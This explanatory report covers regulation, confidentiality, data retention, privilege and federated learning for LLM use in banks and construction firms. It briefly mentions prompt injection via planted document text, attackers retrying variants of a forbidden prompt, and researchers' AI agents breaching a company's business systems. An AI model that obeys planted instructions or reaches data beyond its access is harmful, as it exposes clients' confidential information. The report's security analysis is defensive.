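Federal examiners are also questioning banks, with or without formal guidance. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top US regulators have asked banks about advanced models, including whether they use Chinese technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. It also reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it suggests that regulators worry more about cyberattacks and losing control of AI agents than about a model misreading a covenant.

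Examiners can ask such questions without new AI rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that they already have the tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. General law also still applies. A US lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, even if an LLM made the assessment and nobody knows why.

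### The EU AI Act, use by use

The EU's AI Act covers uses of AI across the economy, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system normally counts as high-risk only if its use is on a list in the Act or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. The same LLM can therefore be high-risk for one task and not for another.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

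| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Checking a company's debt covenant | No | Not applicable |
| Allocating work by behaviour or personal traits | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assigning crews to whichever floor is ready | Probably not | Not applicable |
| Assessing whether a structure is safe | Not on the list | Not applicable |
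| AI as a safety component in a lift | It can be | 2 August 2028 |

The credit entry covers individuals, so most corporate lending falls outside it. It also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act exempts some AI that only prepares material for a human decision, but not if the system profiles people. The high-risk rules probably don't cover an LLM that finds the payslips in a mortgage file, but they do cover one that rates the applicant's reliability from those payslips, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

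Of the listed uses, construction firms are most likely to encounter worker allocation. A scheduling agent that sends electricians to a floor because its walls are finished is using facts about the building, but if it gives urgent jobs to people it predicts won't refuse overtime, it is allocating work by behaviour, and the contractor has a high-risk system. The list also covers hiring and performance monitoring, and some US contractors already use AI for personnel work.

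A firm that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. An employer must tell workers before using such a system at work. A lender must also assess how its system could affect people's fundamental rights.

The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, has heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and testing for accuracy. A firm can become a provider unintentionally, for example if a bank takes a general-purpose LLM not classified as high-risk and uses it to score mortgage applicants. The bank would then have to document a system whose core it didn't build and can't inspect. This is a strong reason to buy a purpose-built credit tool or avoid using the LLM for scoring.

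The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not structural assessment, even though a building collapse can kill people. The list covers safety components used in running some critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply, but an engineer's check of an office floor falls outside it. The omission makes some sense, because the listed uses mostly involve organisations making decisions about individuals who may not be able to challenge them, and building codes and licensed professionals already govern structural safety. However, an engineering firm can't rely on the Act to determine whether a use is dangerous.

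### Outsourcing rules for EU finance

Most firms rent their LLM from another company, and the EU regulates that relationship separately. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other EU financial companies since January 2025. It covers information technology in general and has no special rules for AI.

Under DORA, a bank that buys access to an LLM has to record the contract in a register of its technology suppliers. The contract must state where the supplier processes and stores data, how it protects the data and how the bank gets it back if the supplier fails. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the bank also needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, a tested plan for outages and a way to leave the supplier without disrupting its business.

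A search tool for analysts may not support a critical function, because the analysts can open the credit agreements themselves. If an agent updates the bank's risk system every night, the bank probably has to meet the stricter terms. Firms therefore have to do more to meet outsourcing requirements as they move up the levels, even if they use the same LLM.

A bank that leaves an LLM supplier can connect its software to another model quite quickly, but it has to test the new model because the old one's results don't apply. A realistic exit plan would include a second model that the bank has already tested on its own documents.

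DORA also lets European supervisors oversee technology companies that many financial firms depend on. In November 2025 they designated 19 such companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no stand-alone LLM developer. A bank that uses an LLM through one of those clouds gets some benefit from this oversight, but the supervisors don't check whether the LLM reads covenants correctly.

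### Records and approvals at US brokers

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, which FINRA also enforces, require US brokers to keep their business communications, generally for at least three years. If a broker sends a client an email drafted by an LLM, the firm must keep it like any other. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep the prompt and the rejected drafts. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA suggested that firms store prompts and outputs and track which version of a model they used and when.

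Storing everything would help a firm reconstruct how a wrong figure reached a client, but it also creates a large archive of client information that the firm has to protect and may have to hand over in a lawsuit. An LLM that transcribes meetings could add to the problem by turning conversations that nobody would otherwise have written down into documents the firm must keep.

From late 2021, the SEC fined financial firms more than $2 billion in total for failing to keep business messages that staff sent on personal phones and apps. An employee who drafts client messages in a private chatbot account could leave similar gaps in the firm's records.

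FINRA's communications rules also come close to setting a level of use. A qualified supervisor must normally approve a written message before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, which makes an LLM-drafted newsletter level 2 work. For messages to fewer people, firms can usually review only a risk-based selection, which resembles level 3. FINRA wrote these rules for human authors, but they need little adjustment for a model's drafts. They are harder to apply to a chatbot that answers thousands of customers, because no supervisor sees a reply before the customer does.

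### Regulating the firm or the person who signs

Bank supervisors mostly examine the institution. They ask who owns a system, how the bank tested it and what happens when it fails, and they can do so before anyone has lost money. Construction has no equivalent examiner who asks contractors about their LLMs. Licensing boards regulate the engineer or architect who seals the work, and building inspectors check the plans and the finished building. There are exceptions in both industries, since brokers need named supervisors to approve messages and RICS regulates surveying firms as well as surveyors.

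A bank can justify level 3 use with evidence about the whole system, such as a low error rate across a large sample. This evidence is less useful to an engineer, who is responsible for each sealed drawing. If a model rates 599 of 600 fire doors correctly, a reviewer using the bank's standard might consider that a good result, but the engineer has still sealed a drawing with a wrong rating.

A bank's controls can look thorough even when no one has read the model's output. Construction's rules make sure that someone is responsible, but a small practice may have nobody who can test a model, so its engineer depends on the vendor's accuracy figures, which may come from tests on quite different documents. No regulator is likely to notice this until something goes wrong.

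### Does leaving LLMs out of guidance speed up adoption?

The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 as making room for responsible innovation. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to LLMs had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. A bank might reasonably have given up on letting staff use a closed model to search a manual if it first had to prove the model's conceptual soundness.

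According to the same piece, removing a framework without replacing it leaves the risk in place. Examiners will still ask what the bank has done, and the bank has to guess what they will accept. The piece also cites the Government Accountability Office's conclusion that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was labeled guidance. Banks that learned to treat guidance as binding may remain cautious even when a new document does not mention LLMs.

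A rough comparison with the UK suggests that bringing LLMs into guidance needn't stop adoption. The UK's model risk principles, which have applied to larger banks since 2024, define a model broadly enough to include qualitative output, so they can cover an LLM's text. The Bank of England's survey found that UK firms have still adopted agents widely. The comparison is weak because the survey included many firms that the principles don't cover, and nobody knows how many agents the banks would have had otherwise.

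Leaving LLMs out probably helps most at levels 1 and 2, where full validation is expensive compared with the harm a wrong answer can do. It is unlikely to help much at levels 3 and 4, because a bank that lets an agent update its risk system needs to know the error rate whether or not an examiner asks for it. Clear expectations from the agencies might even speed up adoption at these levels, because a cautious risk department could approve a project once it knew what evidence was enough.

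The new frameworks could make this easier to test. Researchers could compare national banks under the OCC's framework with state-chartered banks of similar size and business to see which group moved LLMs beyond drafting sooner and which had more errors to correct afterwards.

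## Can confidential data be put through a language model?

A firm can usually put confidential data through an LLM if it buys a business service whose terms rule out training on the data and limit its storage, and if the data's owner allows it. A consumer chatbot account is rarely good enough. Documents that a firm has promised to show only to a named group are the hardest to handle, because an LLM supplier is outside that group however good its security is.

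### Whose information it is

Much of an architect's confidential information belongs to the client. Under B101 (2017), the AIA's standard agreement between owner and architect, the architect may pass confidential information to employees, consultants and contractors who need it for the project and accept the same restrictions. An owner could argue that an LLM supplier is none of these. A sensible architect would ask for the owner's written permission before putting a courthouse's security layout through an LLM. Many non-disclosure agreements also require the recipient to return or destroy every copy at the end of the job, which a firm can't promise if its supplier keeps logs.

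The architect and its consultants normally own the copyright in their drawings, and A201 lets a contractor copy them only to carry out the work. That permission probably covers asking an LLM which fire rating a door needs, but it probably doesn't cover training an estimating tool on the drawings for use on later projects.

Banks owe their customers secrecy. In *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924), the English Court of Appeal recognised this duty, with exceptions such as consent and legal compulsion. Swiss law makes a breach of bank secrecy a crime. Privacy laws also protect the personal data in payslips and tax records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a bank needs a written contract that binds an LLM supplier to the bank's instructions, and the supplier needs the bank's authorisation to use subcontractors.

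Inside information is unpublished information that would move the price of a share or bond. EU law lets people disclose it only in the normal course of their work. A deal team that uses an approved LLM under a confidentiality agreement probably meets this test, but a banker who pastes a draft merger agreement into a personal chatbot account probably doesn't.

### A document's path through a hosted service

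Suppose the bank analyst from the covenant example wants to send the credit agreement and the borrower's unpublished accounts to OpenAI's API, which lets a firm's own software call a model. OpenAI's *Your data* describes the terms as of late 2026.

Uploading confidential data to a supplier such as OpenAI discloses it to that supplier. If a credit agreement lets a bank share the borrower's accounts only with its staff and lawyers, the bank breaches the agreement by uploading them, even if OpenAI deletes them immediately. Encryption protects the accounts from interception in transit, but the supplier's servers have to decrypt them before the model can process them.

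OpenAI may then store the file. If the analyst's software puts it in OpenAI's file storage or a hosted search index, it normally stays there until the bank deletes it. If the software instead sends the text with the question, one of OpenAI's main interfaces still stores the exchange for at least 30 days unless the software turns storage off. If the bank forgets to delete a copy, it could breach a promise to destroy documents at the end of a deal.

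Where data is processed matters under privacy law and some client contracts. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose a region for their data, with a 10% surcharge on newer models. If they choose the US or Europe, it can store and process the content there. For the UK, Canada and Australia it promises only regional storage, so a British bank that chose the UK could still have its documents processed abroad.

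By default, OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with similar exceptions, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* While the data is stored, a thief, a court or an authorised reviewer could gain access to inside information, even after the bank has finished using it.

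Training would be the hardest step to undo, because nobody can reliably remove one credit agreement from a model's parameters. OpenAI hasn't trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but some executives still worry. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned companies that they give up proprietary knowledge to AI on top of the money they pay for it. Forlini also found security experts who suspect that AI companies can learn from how customers use their models without training on the data. These are suspicions rather than a documented breach of the terms, and Microsoft has its own products to sell, but customers can't easily check.

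An LLM that uses outside tools sends data to other companies, and OpenAI's retention terms don't bind those companies. If the analyst asks for recent news about the borrower, even the model's search query, such as "Harlow Steel covenant breach", could reveal that the borrower is in trouble.

### What zero retention leaves out

Large customers can ask for zero data retention, under which the supplier doesn't store prompts or responses after answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI's staff also can't review the content. For every customer, OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as apparent child sexual abuse material, because US law requires AI companies to report it. The software would very rarely flag a site photo or scanned drawing.

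The larger gap is that OpenAI's zero retention doesn't cover its file storage, hosted search indexes, custom training, batch processing or hosted agents. A firm at level 1 or 2 can avoid these by keeping its documents on its own systems and sending only the relevant passages with each question. At level 3, a bank extracting covenants from 1,000 loans couldn't use the batch service, which suits large jobs. At level 4, it would have to run the agent's software itself.

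Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes similar exceptions, allowing storage where the company needs it to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic also keeps the results of its automated safety checks, though these reveal much less than the documents.

Suppliers can also change the terms. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. The change applied even to customers with zero retention, and on every cloud service that offered the models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones.

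One adviser told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* covers a report that some large technology companies limited their use of advanced models.

In August, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for misuse across requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a comparable system that would be phased in starting later that autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers would get zero retention on two of the affected models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

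A bank that approved "Claude with zero retention" in May would therefore have had to review that approval in June and again in September. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular models for particular customers, after written notice. Firms would do better to approve a specific model and set of features rather than a supplier, and to have someone read the supplier's notices.

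### When a court orders the supplier to keep data

A court order overrides a supplier's promise to delete data. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge in the case ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

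The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero retention, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero retention. A small architecture practice on a Team plan was therefore more exposed than a large bank on Enterprise, though both were paying customers and neither was involved in the lawsuit.

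OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to hold what it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The company also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the newspapers had listed.

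In January 2026, the district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million older chat logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes three safeguards: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties use the material. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs.

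Nobody has shown that a construction or finance firm's secrets leaked this way. But removing names wouldn't fully protect such a firm, because a chat about a new courthouse with an unusual cell layout may identify the project without naming anyone. Zero retention is the better protection, because a supplier can't hand over data it never stored.

### Are chats with an AI tool privileged?

A firm's opponent in a lawsuit can also ask for its chats. US law has two main protections against this. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

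Bradley Heppner, a finance executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude on his own initiative to write reports about his defence. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection stopped prosecutors from reading them. Attorney-client privilege didn't apply, he found, since Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality because he had accepted a privacy policy that let Anthropic train on chats and disclose them to third parties. The reports weren't work product because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for them and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. The judge also found that Heppner had waived any privilege over information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude.

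The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) points out that the judge applied ordinary privilege principles and didn't hold that using AI always waives privilege. He left open whether the result would have been different if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude.

Several courts in civil cases have protected AI chats as work product. In March, Dominguez Braswell (2026) reasoned in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* that a person normally loses this protection by disclosing material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it. She found that using a chatbot does neither, just as using Gmail doesn't forfeit all privacy. A federal court in Michigan had reached a similar result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, warning that the opposite rule would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment",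 according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*.

The plaintiffs in both cases were representing themselves, so client and lawyer were the same person. A company with lawyers is closer to the dispute described in Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The court in that dispute read the withheld ChatGPT conversations in private and rejected the argument that a non-lawyer necessarily waives work product protection by using ChatGPT. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* argues that the result in all these rulings depended on who was typing and why.

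A contractor's project manager who asks a personal chatbot "how weak is our delay claim?" therefore takes a risk. If the firm wants an LLM's view, its lawyer should ask for the analysis, and staff should use a business account whose terms bar the provider from training on the firm's data. These steps improve the firm's position but don't guarantee protection while the courts disagree.

Courts can also restrict how firms use AI tools with documents they receive from an opponent. The judge in *Morgan* barred the parties from uploading confidential material to an AI tool unless the supplier's contract forbids it to train on inputs, restricts disclosure to third parties and lets the user delete the material on request. Anyone relying on such a contract must keep written proof of its terms. She acknowledged that most free and cheap tools would not meet these conditions. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals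 Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports that another court went further and barred "open-loop" AI tools for all material exchanged in the case, confidential or not. Smith wrote this for Everlaw, which sells a closed alternative.

The conditions in *Morgan* would also be a good starting point for an AI clause in an ordinary non-disclosure agreement. The agreements that owners and architects use rarely contain terms as precise.

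### Ways to reduce the exposure

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise terms without retention | Later access to stored prompts by staff, courts or thieves | Supplier's approval; loss of some features | The supplier still processes readable text and can change its terms |
| Private cloud region | Data leaving a chosen country or cloud provider | Sometimes a surcharge; more setup | The cloud provider's own logs and staff |
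| Confidential computing | The host's staff reading data during processing | Specialist setup; a small slowdown | Physical attacks; anything the software itself stores |
| Redaction | Exposure of names and account numbers | Checking time; lost context | Missed names; clues in the remaining text |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Any LLM supplier receiving the data | Hardware, skilled staff and often a weaker model | Leaks inside the firm |

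A private cloud region mostly changes who holds the data. When a firm uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, the logs stay with Microsoft and OpenAI can't read them. Azure still kept prompts for up to 30 days in early 2025 unless it had approved the customer for an exemption, according to a Microsoft moderator in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025). This suits a firm that already trusts Microsoft with its email and files, and EU banks can use it to help meet the outsourcing rules on data location.

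Confidential computing protects data while the model is processing it. The chip encrypts its working memory so that the cloud company's administrators can't read it. Before sending anything, the customer's software gets a signed record from the chip of the programs running on it, and releases the decryption key only if the record matches an approved version. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical LLM queries on Nvidia's H100 chips. However, in 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from such systems with equipment costing under $1,000, although it required physical access to the server. Someone also has to inspect the approved program, because it could write the documents to a log.

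Redaction works best when the task doesn't depend on the confidential information. A bank can replace a borrower's name with "Company A" and still ask which amendment changed the debt limit. But if its software catches 99% of names and a loan file contains 200, there is about an 87% chance that it misses at least one. The figures may also identify the borrower, since few companies have exactly $430 million of net debt and a recent restructuring. Redaction doesn't work for an architect with a question about a courthouse's confidential layout, because the question can't be answered without the layout.

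A firm can best protect its data from suppliers by running an open-weight model on its own machines. *Existing solutions and limitations of generative AI for construction*, from the New Zealand building research organisation BRANZ, suggests using the cloud for routine questions and public information. It recommends a no-logging business plan or a local model for tender bids, personnel files and proprietary building models. This is a reasonable default, but running a model locally doesn't give a contractor any new rights to the data. For example, training it on an architect's drawings could still infringe the copyright.

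The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December 2026. That lag may hardly matter for finding a clause in a specification, but it could matter more for an agent working through several steps. An average gap also hides large differences between models, so a firm should test the exact model it plans to run.

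Running the model takes money and staff too. Forlini notes that a mini PC can run some small open models but not the most advanced ones. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that firms are "trading control for responsibility". For a builder with one part-time IT contractor, a badly maintained local server could easily be less secure than a large cloud company's servers.

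Choosing a Chinese model brings a political risk. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' reliance on these models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Downloaded parameters can't send documents to anyone by themselves, so a Chinese model on an isolated machine doesn't pose the same confidentiality risk as a chatbot hosted in China. But a contractor that builds federal courthouses might have to replace its model if Congress follows the recommendation.

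Firms that want to learn from each other's data without pooling it have another option, federated learning, which the next section covers.

### Keeping one client's files from another client's team

A local model can still show data to the wrong colleague. Suppose an engineering firm advises two developers who are bidding for the same site. An engineer on one team asks the firm's search tool for recent façade costs, and it returns prices from the other developer's bid. The firm has broken its promise of confidentiality to the other developer, even though the data stayed on its own computers.

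Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can expose confidential files to people who couldn't open the originals, because the tool usually splits files into short passages and copies them into a search index. Even if only six people could open the original folder, the copied passages don't inherit that restriction unless the firm builds it into the index. The tool then has to check who is asking and remove any passages that person isn't allowed to see before the model receives them. Telling the model to keep one client's prices secret is a much weaker safeguard, because the prices are already in its input and a differently worded question may reveal them.

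Ersoz and colleagues rated data sources for use by agents, partly on how well firms can enforce permissions when an agent accesses the data. On this criterion, they rated building models, cost databases and asset registers low, and contracts and reports moderate. This suggests an awkward choice for construction firms, since the sources that software can query most easily are also among the hardest to restrict.

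Permissions also change, so when an engineer leaves a project, the index has to be updated as quickly as the folder's permissions. Search makes old permission mistakes more serious. A folder opened to the whole firm by accident years ago may have gone unnoticed because nobody knew where to look, but a good search tool will find it on the first day.

Banks have a stricter version of this problem, because they must keep staff who hold inside information apart from staff who trade. These information barriers have to cover an LLM tool's indexes, saved chats and stored answers. Even a file title such as "Proposed acquisition of Northgate" could give away a deal. Training a model on the files makes the barriers harder to enforce, because software can't filter a model's parameters by user. A bank should therefore train a shared model only on material that every user of the model may see.

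Agents add to the risk at level 4. An agent that runs under its own account with broad access might open files for a junior employee who has no right to read them, so it should have only the permissions of the person it is working for. Text planted in a document can also cause an agent to reveal or send information.

### Leaks so far

Some of the clearest cases involve staff who used a chatbot without approval. In March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet held personal details of people who had applied to a programme for flood-affected homes. The authority first estimated that up to 3,000 people were affected, and it found no sign that the data had become public. In 2023, Samsung restricted chatbots after employees put internal source code into ChatGPT.

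Customer data has also leaked from suppliers. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. In November 2025, an attacker stole names, email addresses and other account details of some OpenAI API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. OpenAI said the theft didn't include chats, API requests or passwords.

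The 2026 intrusion at Anthropic was also limited. Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, model weights or source code. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its reward programme for finding bugs, but Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

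Access controls inside office software can fail too. In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let its Copilot assistant summarise emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite confidentiality labels that should have stopped it. Microsoft said nobody gained access to emails they couldn't already open.

Published cases can't show how often data leaks, because many leaks probably go unnoticed. An approved tool as easy to use as ChatGPT might have helped the Reconstruction Authority, but a zero-retention contract wouldn't have, because such a contract covers only the accounts a firm pays for.

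## Can firms use each other's data without handing it over?

Firms can train a shared model or search each other's documents without moving the original files. They still have to share something derived from those files, which can reveal confidential information. Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from artificial data and conventional fraud models rather than LLMs. A firm that only wants an LLM to read its own credit agreements or door schedules may not need other firms' data.

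### Three things called "federated"

Federated data stays with its owners while others query it or learn from it under agreed rules. In construction, "federated" also describes a building model made up of separate models, usually one from each discipline, that software displays together. For example, a coordinator can load the structural engineer's model with the mechanical engineer's to see whether a duct runs through a beam. Each author remains responsible for their own model, but the others can usually see it, so this arrangement does little to protect confidential data.

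A federated query runs on each firm's data where it is stored. For example, a bank could ask 12 other banks whether any of them suspects a particular account, and each would check its own records and reply. In federated retrieval, each firm searches its own documents and sends the most relevant passages to an LLM, which writes the answer.

In federated learning, several parties train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of records. This can train a model to recognize typical patterns of fraud across 13 banks, but it is unsuited to finding out whether one account is suspicious or what rating one door needs.

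### How federated averaging works

Google introduced federated learning in 2016 and first used it to improve text prediction on its phone keyboard, according to *IoT Authentication in Federated Learning*. The original method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. A coordinator sends every party the current shared model.
2. Each party trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each party sends back its new parameters, or just the changes.
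4. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to parties with more records, and the next round begins.

If party k has n_k records out of a total of n and sends parameters θ_k, the new shared parameters are:

θ = Σ (n_k / n) θ_k

The same weights apply if the parties send changes to the parameters. Suppose three banks have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 loan records, and for one parameter they propose updates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The shared update is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.20. If the parameter was 1.00, it becomes 1.20. Training a real model repeats this calculation for millions of parameters.

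The largest bank supplies 60% of the average, which is reasonable if all three lend to similar customers. If only the smallest bank lends to farmers, what it has learned about farms counts for a tenth of the average, and it might be better off with its own model. The coordinator also has to trust the record counts the banks report. If the largest bank claimed 60,000 records instead of 6,000, its weight would rise to about 94%.

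### What an update can give away

A simple model shows why updates can leak data. Suppose it predicts a loan's loss by multiplying the borrower's debt ratio by one parameter and its years in business by another, then adding a third. A bank trains it on a single borrower with a debt ratio of 4.3 and seven years in business. If the prediction is off by e, standard training changes the three parameters in proportion to 4.3e, 7e and e. Anyone who sees the update can divide the first two changes by the third and recover both figures exactly.

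Training on thousands of records at once mixes them together and makes them much harder to recover, but more elaborate attacks on the same principle can sometimes reconstruct training data.

Secure aggregation hides each party's update from the coordinator. In the example above, the banks' weighted contributions are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.06. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its contribution and the other subtracts from its own. With secrets of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.40, the banks might send 0.97, −0.18 and −0.59. These numbers look meaningless individually but still add up to 0.20.

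The method requires extra communication and a way to handle a bank dropping out partway through. Sabotage is also harder to detect, because the coordinator can't inspect individual updates. With only three banks, the protection is weak, since any two could subtract their own contributions from the total to work out the third's.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the result. The software caps each record's influence on the update and adds random noise. The strictest form guarantees that including or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 11% when ε is 0.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Accuracy tends to fall most for rare events, which are often the reason for sharing data.

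Protecting individual records also leaves a firm's pricing strategy exposed. A contractor may care more about hiding how aggressively it prices hospital work than about hiding any one invoice, and a model can learn this from hundreds of invoices without revealing any of them. Hiding a whole firm's contribution takes far more noise, which would probably ruin a model trained by only three firms.

A third option, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. *Privacy in Federated Learning* (2024) describes it as strong protection that needs a lot of computing power. Encrypted data may still legally count as personal data, because someone with the key can link it back to a customer.

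### Trials with banks and insurers

The most informative trial is *Project Aurora* (2023), run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. The project created artificial payments within and between countries, planted money-laundering schemes in them, and tested how many launderers conventional machine-learning models could find under four ways of sharing data.

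| Arrangement | Launderers found | Cut in false alarms compared with fixed rules at single banks |
|---|---|---|
| Banks pool data within each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Banks pool data across borders | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools, with federated learning between countries | 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning between all banks, no pooling | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

BIS concluded that banks could find up to three times as many launderers by sharing as a single bank could with fixed rules. But the shared systems also used machine learning, so some of the gain may not come from sharing. The differences between the four arrangements are more reliable evidence.

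Federated learning alone found almost as many launderers as the hybrid arrangement, but it raised far more false alarms and could miss the links between launderers at different banks. Suppose a criminal sends $9,000 from Bank A to Bank B, on to Bank C and back to Bank A. Each bank sees ordinary payments in and out, and none has the whole loop in its records, so averaging their models' parameters can't recover it.

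In 2025, BIS started a second phase of *Project Aurora*, meant to lead to trials in real conditions. BIS was still asking for case studies that summer, according to the project's web page.

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran two experiments with 13 financial institutions (Swift, 2025). In one, banks used a federated query to check intelligence on suspicious accounts across borders in real time. In the other, the institutions used federated learning to train a shared model on ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The single-institution model is a fairer baseline than Aurora's fixed rules, but "twice as effective" could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

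The design Swift developed with Google Cloud included secure aggregation and kept each bank's data encrypted throughout, according to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training*. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions, which will be a harder test because criminals adapt to what banks look for.

Insurers have a similar reason to cooperate, because a single company may have few claims of a given type. In *Privacy-Enhancing Collaborative Information Sharing through Federated Learning*, Dong, Quan and colleagues (2024) trained one model of claims losses across several insurance datasets and reported better predictions.

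None of these trials used an LLM, and nobody acted on the results. If an investigator checks every account such a model flags, its use resembles level 2. A model that blocked payments by itself would be level 4, and false alarms like Aurora's would freeze innocent customers' accounts.

### Trials with LLMs

Federated learning also works for fine-tuning, which means training an existing LLM further on examples of a particular task. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, used a public collection of 4,840 sentences from financial news. They divided the training sentences unevenly among five imaginary institutions and taught models to label each sentence as positive, negative or neutral for investors. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B reached these accuracies:

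- **Each institution alone:** 69.1% on average
- **Federated learning:** 86.3%
- **All data pooled:** 87.2%

The five institutions trained a small add-on instead of the whole model, so together they exchanged only about 1.5 GB in each of four rounds. A compressed version needed about 21 GB of graphics memory, and a bank can easily afford hardware with that much.

The gain from cooperation depends on how badly each institution does alone. The uneven split gave some institutions few examples of one label, which makes training alone look worse. With a different model, a lighter training method and a second set of financial texts, the institutions averaged 85.6% alone and 86.8% with federated learning. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues work for Sherpa.ai, which sells the federated learning platform they used. They tested no defences against leaks, such as differential privacy, which might have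 reduced the gain.

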